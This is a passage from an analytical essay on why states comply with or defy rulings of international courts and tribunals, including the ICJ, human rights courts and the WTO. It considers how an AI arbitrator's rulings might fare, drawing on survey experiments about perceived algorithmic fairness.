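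The best-known recent orders concern people in immediate danger. In 2020 the Court told Myanmar to do everything in its power to prevent genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case. In 2024 it made three orders against Israel over the war in Gaza, including one to halt its offensive in Rafah. Garay and colleagues conclude that the three governments largely ignored these orders. Venezuela did the same in May 2025. It elected a governor for Essequibo, a region it claims but Guyana controls, three weeks after the Court told it not to.

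States comply far more readily with orders to file reports than with orders on substance. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), every state that the Court has ordered to report on its compliance has filed a report, even though about half the orders on substance since 2001 have failed. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, because a report requires almost nothing of a government. Reports may now become slightly harder to fake. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that the Court amended its rules to make the reports public from February 2026, so outsiders can compare a government's account with events.

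A government can also defy an order until it lapses. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* recounts that the Court later found it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that this judgment probably ended Russia's duty under the order to suspend the invasion, though not its duty to stop under general international law. By then, Russia had been in breach of the order for almost two years.

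An order that the loser ignores can still influence other people. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, expected campaigners in the Netherlands to cite the first Gaza order in a lawsuit against the export of aircraft parts to Israel. A week later, a Dutch appeals court told the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, though the lawsuit predated the order. Alexianu thought such pressure was more likely to work on Israel, which relies on Western allies, than on Russia. By the end of 2025, however, it had not been enough to make either country comply with the Court's orders.

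### Four losers compared

Two losers who seemed equally likely to resist have sometimes behaved very differently. The table compares one case of obedience with three of defiance.

| Ruling | Loser's consent | What the loser had to do | Who held the ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakassi, 2002 | Declaration from 1965; Nigeria objected to the case | Leave a peninsula | Nigeria | Withdrawal from 2006, complete by 2008 |
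| Nicaragua v. United States, 1986 | Declaration from 1946; the US objected and walked out | Stop backing rebels and pay damages | No land at stake | Defiance |
| Eritrea–Ethiopia, 2002 | Agreement made for this dispute | Give up the town of Badme | Ethiopia | Refusal for 16 years, then acceptance without a handover |
| South China Sea, 2016 | Treaty clause; China refused to take part | Respect Philippine rights at sea | China, in key places | Defiance |

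Nigeria and Cameroon had contested Bakassi, a swampy peninsula with waters rich in oil and fish, for at least 20 years. The Court gave it to Cameroon, although Nigerian troops held it and most of its residents were Nigerian. Nigeria at first refused to leave. The UN Secretary-General's office then mediated for almost four years, and a joint commission worked out how to mark the border, withdraw the troops and protect the residents. The two presidents signed an agreement in June 2006, with Western governments as witnesses, and Nigerian troops began to leave that summer. Nigeria had also won on other points in the same judgment, including the maritime boundary and much of the land border.

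In the Nicaragua case, the United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, and stopped taking part when the Court rejected that argument. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, a rebel force, and by mining Nicaragua's harbours. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year, and in October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The United States never paid reparations. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought the case.

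Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a war from 1998 to 2000 that began at Badme, a small border town, and killed tens of thousands of people. In the peace agreement, both promised to accept the decision of a five-member boundary commission as final and binding. In April 2002 the commission drew a line that put Badme in Eritrea. Ethiopia, which held the town, refused to hand it over. The commission could only publish the border as a list of map coordinates and close down. Ethiopia's new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, accepted the decision in 2018, but Ethiopia did not withdraw from Badme. Eritrean troops took it during the war in the Ethiopian region of Tigray that began in 2020.

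The South China Sea ruling, made by arbitrators under the Law of the Sea Convention, is the one clear failure on Webb's list. The arbitrators found that China had no historic rights to resources across most of that sea and had violated the Philippines' rights in its own economic zone. China called the award "null and void". The Philippines had won, but for some years it did not insist on the award, because Rodrigo Duterte, who had just become president, hoped for better relations with China. He later dismissed the award as a "piece of paper". China has at times let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, a reef it seized in 2012. But its coastguard guarded a floating barrier there in 2023, and in 2025 China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve.

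Neither consent to the particular case nor the economic value of the territory explains why Nigeria complied and Ethiopia did not. Ethiopia had agreed to let the commission decide this border and still rejected its ruling, while Nigeria had contested the Court's jurisdiction and eventually withdrew from Bakassi. Bakassi was worth far more than Badme, but an Ethiopian government that gave up Badme would have had to tell its people that their soldiers had died for a foreign town.

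Power explains more. The United States and China could veto any action by the Security Council, and neither Nicaragua nor the Philippines could make them obey. But Ethiopia had no veto, and Nigeria was much stronger than Cameroon. Outsiders may have made the difference between those two. Foreign governments and the UN stayed involved in Bakassi for years and helped make Nigeria's withdrawal easier. Western governments put little pressure on Ethiopia, an important partner in a troubled region.

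Possession also matters, because a loser that already holds the land can defy a ruling by doing nothing. The winner then has to start a fight to change anything. Eritrea had just lost a war, so Ethiopia had little reason to expect it to fight again. The ruling therefore could not serve as a focal point as it would between two sides equally ready to hold firm.

A state that holds the disputed land may still give it up, though. Libya held the Aouzou Strip, 114,000 square kilometres of desert, when the Court awarded it to Chad in February 1994. Libya first sent more troops, then withdrew by the end of May, monitored by UN observers. It had already lost the war with Chad and was short of money, so it had less to gain from staying. Gabon faced a similar test in May 2025, when the Court found that Equatorial Guinea had title to Mbanié, an island where Gabon had kept soldiers since 1972. Both states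 had submitted that dispute by special agreement.

### India and the Indus rivers

India's conduct shows that a government can obey one tribunal and reject another. In 2020 arbitrators under the Law of the Sea Convention ruled that India could not try two Italian marines accused of killing two Indian fishermen. The case had caused great anger in India, but its Supreme Court ended the criminal proceedings in June 2021, once Italy had paid compensation for the victims' families and their boat's owner.

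India, by contrast, rejected two arbitration rulings in 2025 in its dispute with Pakistan over the Indus rivers. A 1960 treaty divides the rivers between the two countries and provides for arbitration. India had taken part in an earlier case, in which the arbitrators ruled in 2013 that it could divert water for a power station as long as it left a minimum flow for Pakistan. But when Pakistan began another case, over the design of Indian dams, India refused to recognise the arbitrators, arguing that the treaty required a neutral expert to decide the matter. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended its participation in the treaty. The arbitrators ruled in June that this did not end their authority, and in August that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's use.

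India is upstream, so it controls the dams whatever the arbitrators decide. Obeying the Indus awards would also have meant accepting that the treaty was still in force, when suspending it was India's main way of putting pressure on Pakistan. India would have given up that leverage for almost nothing in return, whereas the marines' case required it to give up two prosecutions but brought money for the victims.

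### Letting every state enforce

Garay and colleagues want states to face greater consequences for defying the Court, without relying on the Security Council. They argue that because the UN Charter bans war, states need a peaceful way to settle disputes, and the Charter created the Court to provide one. A state that ignores a judgment therefore damages a system that protects everyone, so in their view the loser owes compliance to all states as well as to the winner. Lawyers call such a duty *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all".

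If they are right, any state could take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are lawful in response to another state's breach. A government might freeze the loser's assets or refuse landing rights to its airlines, even if a treaty guaranteed those rights. Countermeasures must be reversible, proportionate and free of force, and must aim to bring the loser back into compliance. States could coordinate them through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

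One obstacle to enforcement by other states is the Court's own statute, under which a decision binds only the parties to the case. Garay and colleagues reply that this settles who has to comply, but not to whom they owe it. If you promise to wash the dishes, only you have to wash them, but you may owe it to the whole family. Another obstacle is that Article 94 of the UN Charter names only the Security Council. The US Supreme Court has read recourse to the Council as the only remedy, but Garay and colleagues point out that nothing in the text makes it the only one. The law is unsettled, since the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on such questions, deliberately left open whether states without a direct injury may take countermeasures.

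Even if the legal argument succeeds, the sanctions may be too weak. Garay and colleagues call the injury to the Court significant when they argue for the duty, but in answering the fear that their proposal would cause chaos, they describe the injury to other states as relatively mild and say that countermeasures would have to be modest too. Modest sanctions could persuade a government that was almost willing to comply, but they are unlikely to sway one that is fighting a war. Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions on Russia after 2022, and the invasion continued.

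The proposal also lets states enforce rulings but doesn't require them to. A country that froze a large neighbour's assets would bear the burden alone, while every other state would share the benefit of a stronger Court. Small states might act together, as Garay and colleagues hope, but each would have to resist the temptation to leave enforcement to the others.

The argument does not automatically extend to an AI arbitrator, because it rests on the Court's special place in the Charter. Garay and colleagues say that applying it to other tribunals would require a separate justification. States that created an AI arbitrator could instead agree in its founding treaty that if one of them defied a ruling, the others would be allowed to punish it.

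### Do states submit only what they can afford to lose?

There is plenty of evidence that states keep their most important disputes away from judges, and the high compliance rates might be lower if they didn't. When Llamzon wrote, the United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States had ended its own during the Nicaragua case. Llamzon also quotes Eric Posner's finding that the share of states with declarations fell from 60% in 1950 to 34%, while new treaties giving the Court jurisdiction dropped from 9.7 a year in 1946–1965 to 1.3 a year in 1986–2004. Mitchell and Hensel's list of excluded cases includes six that the Court could not decide, such as Britain's claims against Argentina and Chile over Antarctica and Greece's against Turkey over the Aegean.

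The Court may also filter cases. Llamzon suggested that compliance improved after the Nicaragua case because the judges became more cautious about claiming jurisdiction. If a court declines cases in which it expects the loser to ignore the ruling, its compliance record will improve even if losing states are no more willing to comply.

The best reply compares cases by how states consented to them. Shigeru Oda, who sat on the Court for more than 25 years, expected states to obey judgments in disputes they had chosen to submit and to defy judgments in cases an opponent had forced on them. If willingness to lose fully explained compliance, he should have been right. But among judgments since the Nicaragua case, Llamzon examined those where the winner had alleged non-compliance, and found that how a case reached the Court poorly predicted what the loser did. Webb also reports that earlier studies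 found little or no link between the basis of consent and compliance. Paulson, however, saw a direct relation between a state's willingness to appear before the Court and its compliance.

Mitchell and Hensel found that the high compliance rate was not limited to friendly democracies. All nine rulings between two non-democracies eventually led to compliance, and the one failure was between two democracies. Their main study looked more broadly at agreements to settle territorial, river and maritime claims, and concluded that involving international institutions increases compliance. This is a better comparison than counting judgments alone, although governments may also turn to institutions when they are already close to settling.

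These studies weaken the selection objection but don't defeat it. Llamzon's result makes it unlikely that a state's willingness to appear in a particular case fully explains compliance, and Bakassi is a clear example of a reluctant state accepting a serious loss. But a state also makes a choice when it leaves its declaration in force, and it can exclude the disputes it fears most. States' choices had therefore affected which cases were in both of the groups Llamzon compared. Nobody can observe how the losing states would have behaved in disputes that no court was allowed to judge, and people most often propose a new kind of arbitrator for those disputes.

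### What an AI arbitrator could expect

An AI arbitrator would probably attract different disputes from those that reach the World Court. A case there can take many years and cost millions of dollars, which discourages states from bringing small claims and gives them time to settle large ones. If an AI could rule in a week for a few thousand dollars, states would no longer have these reasons to hold back small claims, and they would have little time to settle large ones before a ruling.

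Suppose that a region has 100 disputes. In 60 of them little is at stake, and losers would comply 95% of the time. In the other 40 the stakes are high, and losers would comply 30% of the time. A slow human court that hears 30 of the minor disputes and two of the serious ones would have a compliance rate of 91%. An AI that hears all 60 minor disputes and 20 serious ones would have a rate of only 79%, even if losers were just as willing to obey it as the court. The AI would look less authoritative, although losers would have obeyed about 63 of its rulings and only 29 of the court's. If the AI attracted mainly minor disputes, its rate would exceed the court's, but that wouldn't show that losers were more willing to obey it. A fair comparison would have to match disputes by how much the loser stood to give up.

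Speed may improve compliance less than one might expect. Provisional measures are the World Court's fastest decisions, and losers obey them least. This is probably mainly because the Court reserves them for urgent cases, so they come in the middle of wars and other emergencies. But an AI that advertised its speed would attract the same kinds of emergencies. A quick ruling also does not make a quick withdrawal possible. Webb points out that governments may need time to understand a judgment, win support at home and plan how to carry it out. Nigeria needed almost four years and a great deal of diplomacy to withdraw.

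An AI could be more useful in drafting the order. In 2022 the Court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan ships in Nicaragua's waters, and Colombian officials replied that nobody had ordered their navy to leave. An AI could search a draft for such loopholes before the arbitrator issued it, and propose a timetable, a way to check each step and protections for the people affected. This would reduce honest misunderstandings and make excuses harder to find. It would not have made China or the United States comply, because both already understood what the rulings against them required.

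An AI arbitrator would also need someone to help carry out its rulings. In Bakassi and the Aouzou Strip, the UN supplied mediators or observers whom both sides were willing to admit. Without such an institution behind it, an AI arbitrator would be weaker than the World Court even if states respected its reasoning equally. Its founders could reduce this weakness by arranging in advance who would monitor a withdrawal, who would mediate if the loser stalled, and which governments would guarantee the result.

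## Pressure from inside the losing state

A losing government's own judges, officials, legislators and voters often want it to comply, and a ruling helps them press for compliance. A national judge may follow the ruling when a similar case comes to court. An official who wants a reform can tell the finance ministry that the country now has a legal duty to pay for it. An opposition politician can ask why the government is breaking its word, and a campaign group can point out that judges have already found the policy unlawful. A government that ignores all of them risks losing lawsuits and votes. Defiance can therefore carry an expected sanction (qS in the compliance condition) even when no other country acts.

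### Cover for an unpopular concession

A ruling can also help a leader who would like to comply but fears the voters. The cost of complying, c, then has two parts: what the country gives up, and what the leader suffers politically for giving it up. Suppose a president could end a border dispute by handing over land worth 20, and the settlement would bring trade and security worth 35. If voters' anger would add a political loss of 25, the total loss is 45 and the president refuses. If a court orders the same concession, the president can blame the court. If that reduces the political loss from 25 to 10, the total falls to 30 and the president hands over the land. The ruling works as long as it removes at least 10 of the 25. But if the land were worth 40, shifting the blame wouldn't be enough, because the land alone would be worth more than the settlement.

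Political scientists call this political cover. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, looked for it in nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about 348 territorial disputes. Leaders turned to a court or an arbitrator instead of bargaining more often when they were highly accountable to political opponents at home, and when the public cared a great deal about the territory. This fits the theory, since those leaders had the most to fear from a voluntary concession. But disputes that stir up the public are also harder to settle by talking, and some leaders may have gone to court because they had run out of other options.

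Allee and Huth studied the decision to seek a legal ruling and did not examine what the loser did afterwards. Their result still bears on compliance, because a leader who goes to court for political cover has usually already decided that losing would be bearable. Some of the high compliance that Mitchell and Hensel found in territorial cases may come from losers who wanted a court to order them to do what they already thought was worthwhile.

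Trade disputes offer more direct evidence. A government accused of breaking World Trade Organization rules can settle with its accuser or let the case go to a panel of judges. *Why Not Bargain?* argues that some governments choose the panel because its ruling lets them make concessions that would be unpopular at home. Trade rulings that endorse more of the loser's case also make compliance faster and more likely when the loser's legislature has to act, but make no observable difference when the government can act alone. We would expect this pattern if rulings give governments political cover by persuading domestic opponents. An AI arbitrator could easily endorse parts of the loser's case in its reasoning, but these endorsements would lose their value if everyone knew that it gave them to every loser.

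A government that can blame the arbitrator for a loss may still refuse to comply. Ethiopia's government could have blamed the boundary commission for the loss of Badme, but it refused to give up the town.

### How Europe's governments supervise each other

The human rights courts have the longest record of domestic pressure on governments to comply. These courts let individuals bring cases against their own governments, so the winner often lives in the losing state and has a lawyer, a local press and a reason to keep complaining. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears cases against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union.

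The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises what happens after a judgment. The losing state has six months to submit a plan for complying or a report on what it has done. It may have to pay the victim and remedy the victim's situation, for instance by releasing them from prison or reopening their trial. It may also have to change a law or practice to prevent the same thing from happening to others. If no plan arrives, the Committee's staff send a reminder, and if the state sends neither a plan nor an explanation within three more months, they propose the case for closer scrutiny. The Committee can question a minister in front of other governments, but unlike the European Union's court, it cannot fine a state. It closes the case once it is satisfied that the state has complied.

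Campaigners can write to the Committee too, and contradict a government's account of its progress. They and national human rights institutions sent 225 such submissions in 2025, up from 90 in 2016, according to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026).

At the end of 2025, 3,889 cases were pending against member states. During the year, the Committee had closed 949 cases and received 921 new ones from the Court. The most informative cases are the "leading" ones, which expose a problem likely to produce more victims until the state reforms something. The Committee closed 194 of these in 2025 and still had 1,162 pending. Of those closed, 56 had taken less than two years and 85 more than five. Of those still pending, 526 (45%) were more than five years old.

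None of these figures is a compliance rate. A case can still be pending after the state has paid the victim and drafted a law, because parliament has yet to pass it. A closed case does not always mean that the government has solved the underlying problem. The number of pending cases fell from 8,368 in 2016 to 3,568 in 2019, largely because the Committee began closing cases about known problems once the individual victims had received redress, even if the reform was still outstanding.

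The backlog is also concentrated, with six states accounting for about 65% of it. Ukraine alone has 904 cases, compared with nine for Denmark. Ukraine nevertheless kept filing reports during the war and had 97 cases closed in 2025. It struggles even to find some of the people it owes money, because the war has displaced them. Both facts support Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from a lack of means.

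Türkiye, by contrast, had 64 cases closed in 2025, according to the Council of Europe, but its government still would not release Osman Kavala, a philanthropist whose imprisonment the Court had condemned. The Committee raised his case at every human rights meeting it held that year and at its ordinary meetings as well. A government can evidently carry out many judgments and still defy the one it objects to most.

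### Money comes more easily than prosecutions

European governments usually pay what they owe in European Court of Human Rights cases. In 2025 they made 599 of 831 payments (72%) on time. Those figures exclude 1,066 cases in which the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers was still awaiting proof of payment at the end of the year. In 691 of them, the deadline had passed more than six months earlier. But the Council of Europe traces the problem mainly to Ukraine and Azerbaijan, and most members pay diligently. The sums are small for governments. All the Court's awards against members in 2025 came to €99.6 million, of which Romania owed €69 million.

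The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states in Latin America and the Caribbean, allows a sharper comparison because it often issues several kinds of order in one judgment. By mid-2013 it had checked compliance with 112 judgments that contained 330 orders of five common kinds.

| What the state had to do | Orders | Fully obeyed | Partly obeyed | Not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
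| Publish the judgment | 79 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Apologise in public | 40 | 73% | – | 27% |
| Pay compensation | 100 | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Change its laws | 39 | 31% | 18% | 51% |
| Investigate and punish those responsible | 72 | 3% | 28% | 69% |

The 3% in the last row represents two cases. In one, from Brazil, the Court accepted that the time limit for prosecution had run out. The other, from Peru, is the only case in which a state fully obeyed the order by convicting the people responsible. The partial successes are cases in which the state had punished at least one person.

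Only compensation carried an automatic penalty for delay, which was interest on late payments. But states published judgments and apologised at least as readily as they paid, so the threat of a penalty can't explain most of the pattern. A better explanation is the number of people who have to cooperate. A president can apologise without asking anyone, but a new law needs a majority in the legislature. A prosecution needs police, prosecutors and judges to act, sometimes against soldiers or officials with powerful friends, and it needs evidence, which may have disappeared. A ruling gives all these people a reason to act, but any of them can block compliance.

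Compliance looks much lower when counted by judgment instead of by order. States had fully obeyed 171 of the 330 orders, or 52%, but only 16 of the 112 judgments, or 14%, because most judgments contained at least one difficult order. An arbitrator who orders only money will therefore look far more authoritative than one who also orders reform, even if the losing parties are the same. Compliance also improved over time. Between the end of 2008 and mid-2013, the share of orders to change the law that states had fully obeyed rose from 21% to 31%, and the share of prosecution orders that they had wholly ignored fell from 86% to 69%.

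An AI arbitrator would not make a legislature vote faster. This matters for disputes about AI, because private companies build most of the advanced systems. If an arbitrator ordered a government to stop one of its companies from training a model, the government might first need a new law, and then a regulator and a court willing to apply it against a rich employer. Such an order would be much closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

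### What happens when a government stops answering

Russia left the Council of Europe in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. It is still legally bound to carry out judgments about anything it did before September 2022. But it has not communicated with the Committee about those judgments since March 2022, and it has passed laws that obstruct cooperation. At the end of 2025, 3,025 cases were pending against Russia, in addition to the 3,889 against members. The Committee had no information about payment in 1,748 of the Russian cases, and Russia owed more than €3 billion, including the sums in two cases that Georgia had brought.

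The break explains only part of the backlog. Of the 3,025 judgments, 1,994 had become final before Russia left, though Russia might have carried out some of those if it had stayed. Its government had also been removing the people who might have demanded compliance. The Russian cases that reached the Committee in 2025 include judgments about the closure of news outlets critical of the war, and about state employees who lost their jobs for reporting irregularities. The Committee also deplored the growing number of people imprisoned in Russia for criticising the government. Domestic pressure depends on journalists who can publish, lawyers who can sue and officials who can object without being dismissed. Where a government has silenced them, nobody inside the country can use a ruling to press it to comply.

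A state can also stop cooperating without leaving. Azerbaijan is still a member, but it sent the Committee nothing between 18 March 2025 and the end of the year. The Committee closed seven Azerbaijani cases in 2025, down from 70 in 2024, and recorded one on-time payment, down from 25. Even payment, the easiest kind of compliance, had nearly stopped, or at least the government had stopped reporting it.

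These cases point to a difficulty for any treaty between an open society and a closed one. Even if both lost equally often, the open society would face more pressure from its own courts and press to comply, and its negotiators would know this before they signed. They might reasonably refuse to sign unless something outside the closed society held its government to the same standard. But compliance doesn't always require domestic pressure, since non-democracies have also carried out World Court rulings in disputes with each other.

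### How people judge a machine's ruling

Even if an AI's ruling were legally binding, a leader might struggle to defend complying with it if the public thought it absurd to obey a machine. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied procedural fairness (how fair people think a process is, whatever its result), argued that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. If people thought an AI arbitrator's procedure was unfair, they might be less willing to accept its rulings.

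In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who loses a case. In one version, he loses an arbitration over a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the others, he is refused bail or receives the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could trace how much each factor had counted. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

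On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the differences between these three gaps could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 5,086 people, limited to the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. In both experiments, a hearing raised the score by about 0.3 points, and so did a decision that others could trace.

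Offering a hearing or a traceable decision does not narrow the gap in perceived fairness if both judges do it, because it helps the human about as much as the machine. The gap disappeared when the machine offered both and the human offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting, and it may be practical, since a machine can give everyone a hearing at little cost. An AI arbitrator might then look as fair as an overworked tribunal that decides from written submissions alone, but matching the World Court, which holds public hearings and publishes long judgments, would be harder. The traceable decisions in the experiment followed a flowchart that others could rerun with different facts. The experiment did not test the kind of explanation a language model most readily gives, which is an essay that may not show how the model reached its answer.

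Chen and colleagues estimate that people marked the algorithm down largely because they doubted its accuracy, which accounts for 29% of the gap, and its thoroughness, which accounts for 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's point of view account for 12%, and doubts about whether he felt he had a chance to speak account for only 2%. This breakdown depends on strong assumptions that nobody can check directly. If it is roughly right, a public record of accurate rulings would improve an AI arbitrator's standing more than a sympathetic manner would.

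In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022), 1,822 participants across two experiments imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. They trusted the automated judge less than the human one. The researchers expected lower trust to make people less willing to submit a case to a court. Lawyers were similarly reluctant to be the first to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator.

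Yalcin and colleagues cite research by Ayelet Sela, who found that people judged the procedure fair when software acted as a mediator and unfair when it acted as an arbitrator. People can refuse a software mediator's suggestion, so they have less reason to object to it.

### Newer experiments and the human reviewer

Both studies came before ChatGPT, when few participants would have used a capable AI. Newer work finds more mixed attitudes but has not reversed the result. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), people who considered AI in legal mediation gave an average of 3.28 out of 5 to the statement that its benefits outweigh its risks. They rated the fairness of AI recommendations in general at 2.92, just below the midpoint. Many people can apparently find AI useful in a dispute without being convinced it is fair.

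Keeping a human in charge does not remove the penalty. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, showed 1,800 Americans descriptions of judges who set bail or passed sentence with varying amounts of help from AI. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than those who used AI. An AI-drafted award may therefore lose some legitimacy even if a human signs it. But every description included a human judge, so the experiment can't show how much a human reviewer would narrow the gap in legitimacy between a human judge and an AI acting alone.

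Black participants trusted the AI-assisted decisions more than white and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a similar result from a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, in which people were generally averse to AI judges but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more. One plausible reason is that people compare AI with the courts they know. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. A government that expects human judges to favour its rival might likewise think better of an AI arbitrator, as long as it did not suspect the AI of the same bias.

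Some evidence also suggests that people would accept AI judges with particular qualities. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* found that people thought AI in criminal courts more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings and motives of those involved. Current language models can discuss motives fluently, but they do not reliably give the same answer to the same question. Not every study finds that people prefer humans. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

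These experiments measure opinions about fairness, trust and legitimacy, not whether a loser pays. Chen's participants were bystanders who had lost nothing, and Yalcin's imagined an amicable divorce that no judge had yet decided. McAdams and Nadler's spinner game did record what people did when obedience cost them money, and the random device still influenced their choices. People may follow a machine's ruling they dislike, or approve of AI judges in a survey but resist a ruling that takes their house.

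### Would an AI's ruling protect a leader?

Bystanders' opinions matter more for a president's political cover than for an ordinary loser's obedience, because the voters a president fears are mostly bystanders themselves. They won't read the ruling and will judge it from a short description much like the ones in these experiments. But they belong to the losing side and may feel strongly about the land, whereas few of Chen's participants can have cared about John's camera.

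In the earlier example, the court's order removed 15 of the president's 25 units of political damage, and the president needed it to remove at least 10 to comply. An AI could therefore provide a third less cover than the court and still secure compliance. With any less, the president would defy it. A modest loss of perceived fairness would change the outcome only for leaders who were close to indifferent between complying and defying, but those are also the leaders for whom cover matters.

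An AI arbitrator has some advantages as a scapegoat. It has no nationality and no career to advance, and opponents can't claim that a foreign government entertained it. But the losing state's leader chose to submit to it, and an opponent could say that the leader had let a computer give away the country's land. An opponent could also cite another AI model's contrary answer in parliament. Human judges are at least recognisable authorities, with robes and decades of experience, and voters already know what it means to lose in court.

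A leader could reduce this risk before the case began by getting the legislature to approve the treaty that named the AI, with votes from the opposition. Legislators would then find it harder to call the arrangement ridiculous after a loss. The vote would also give domestic judges and campaigners a legal duty to cite that holds whether or not the public likes machines. If a respected human reviewed and signed the ruling, the leader could point to that person, although Fine's results suggest that some voters would still hold the AI against the reviewer.

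In a closer test, researchers would tell voters that their government had given up disputed territory after a negotiation, a human court's ruling or an AI's ruling, and then ask whether they still supported it. If support after the AI's ruling were no higher than after a negotiation, the ruling would have given the government no political cover, even if people thought AI was fair in disputes about cameras and divorces.

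## Permission to retaliate: trade rulings

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers most of the rules of international trade, gives the winner of a case more help than the World Court does. If the losing government keeps breaking the rules, the WTO can let the winner break some of its own promises in return, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The WTO decides whether the winner may retaliate and by how much, but it doesn't fine anyone or seize anything itself.

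### From complaint to retaliation

Suppose country A taxes imported steel, and country B thinks the tax is illegal. The two must first hold talks, which often settle the dispute. *Remedies and Compliance* (Vidigal, 2022) reports that governments had requested talks 535 times by the end of 2019, but only 205 of those disputes led to a ruling. If the talks fail, B asks for a panel, a small group of trade experts who judge the case. A can block the first request but not the second, according to *Dispute Settlement Procedures under WTO*, a guide by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

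If the panel finds the tax illegal, it recommends in its report that A bring the tax into line with the rules. It cannot make A compensate B for past losses. Either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court that can uphold, change or reverse the panel's findings, but all seven of its seats have been empty since 2020.

The report takes legal effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, because the members adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. A then gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply, and an arbitrator sets the length if the two sides can't agree. If A later says it has complied and B disagrees, a compliance panel decides who is right. Its report can also be appealed.

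If A still hasn't complied, A and B can negotiate compensation, which in practice means any deal that B will accept. If they don't agree within 20 days, B can ask for permission to retaliate. Lawyers call this the suspension of concessions, because B stops honouring promises it made to A. An arbitrator caps the retaliation at the harm that A's breach does to B. In 32 of the 36 requests examined on VoxEU, an economics website, the winner wanted to raise tariffs on goods. If that would be impractical or ineffective, B can ask to retaliate in another field, such as by ignoring A's patents. The permission ends when A complies or the two sides settle.

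The cap is based on the winner's loss, which may be less than the loser's gain. Suppose the steel tax is worth 40 a year to A's government and costs B 25. If B retaliates up to the cap and A loses the full 25, A is still 15 a year better off keeping the tax. Retaliation also doesn't make up for the years before it starts, so if the case takes five years, A keeps the 200 it gained in that time. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, argues that stalling benefits a government for this reason, and that a government known for stalling may discourage others from filing complaints.

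### How often losers comply

Most losing governments eventually comply. Davey's *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* reports 83% compliance in the system's first ten years. Reich found about 80% for 1995–2015, and Vidigal's figures imply that more than 90% of rulings up to 2019 led to compliance or a settlement.

The last two figures differ partly because Reich and Vidigal counted different events as failures. Of the 141 disputes in which a government had broken at least one rule, Reich counted 27 as failures because the winner asked for permission to retaliate. Vidigal counted 14 failures in 205 disputes, including only those that reached an arbitrator who had to set the amount of retaliation. Both methods count a dispute as a success if the winner never asked to retaliate, whether or not the loser complied. Reich's also counts a failure even if the loser complied soon after the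 winner's request.

Reich counts a dispute between the European Union and the United States over American copyright law as a failure because the EU asked for permission to retaliate. Vidigal's method counts the same case as a success because no arbitrator ever set an amount for retaliation. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, shows that the United States was still filing progress reports on the case in February 2026 and had reached addendum 243. The EU had itself reached addendum 206 in a case about genetically modified crops.

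Governments that lose WTO disputes may stall because they misread the rules or because they don't want to comply. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) contrast the view that WTO rulings deter and punish cheating with the view, close to Chayes and Chayes's, that they clarify rules governments don't fully understand. Reich favours the first view for the stubborn cases. Compliance panels issued 36 reports up to 2016, and only three found that the loser had fully complied. Reich doubts that so many governments could have been honestly mistaken. But Kucik, in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, found that the accused government loses about 92% of ordinary WTO disputes, the same share as in Reich's compliance cases. Governments seem to bring only the cases they expect to win, so the high failure rate is weak evidence about the loser's honesty. Reich's better evidence is that the winner went on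 to request retaliation in 21 of the 33 cases in which the panel found against the loser.

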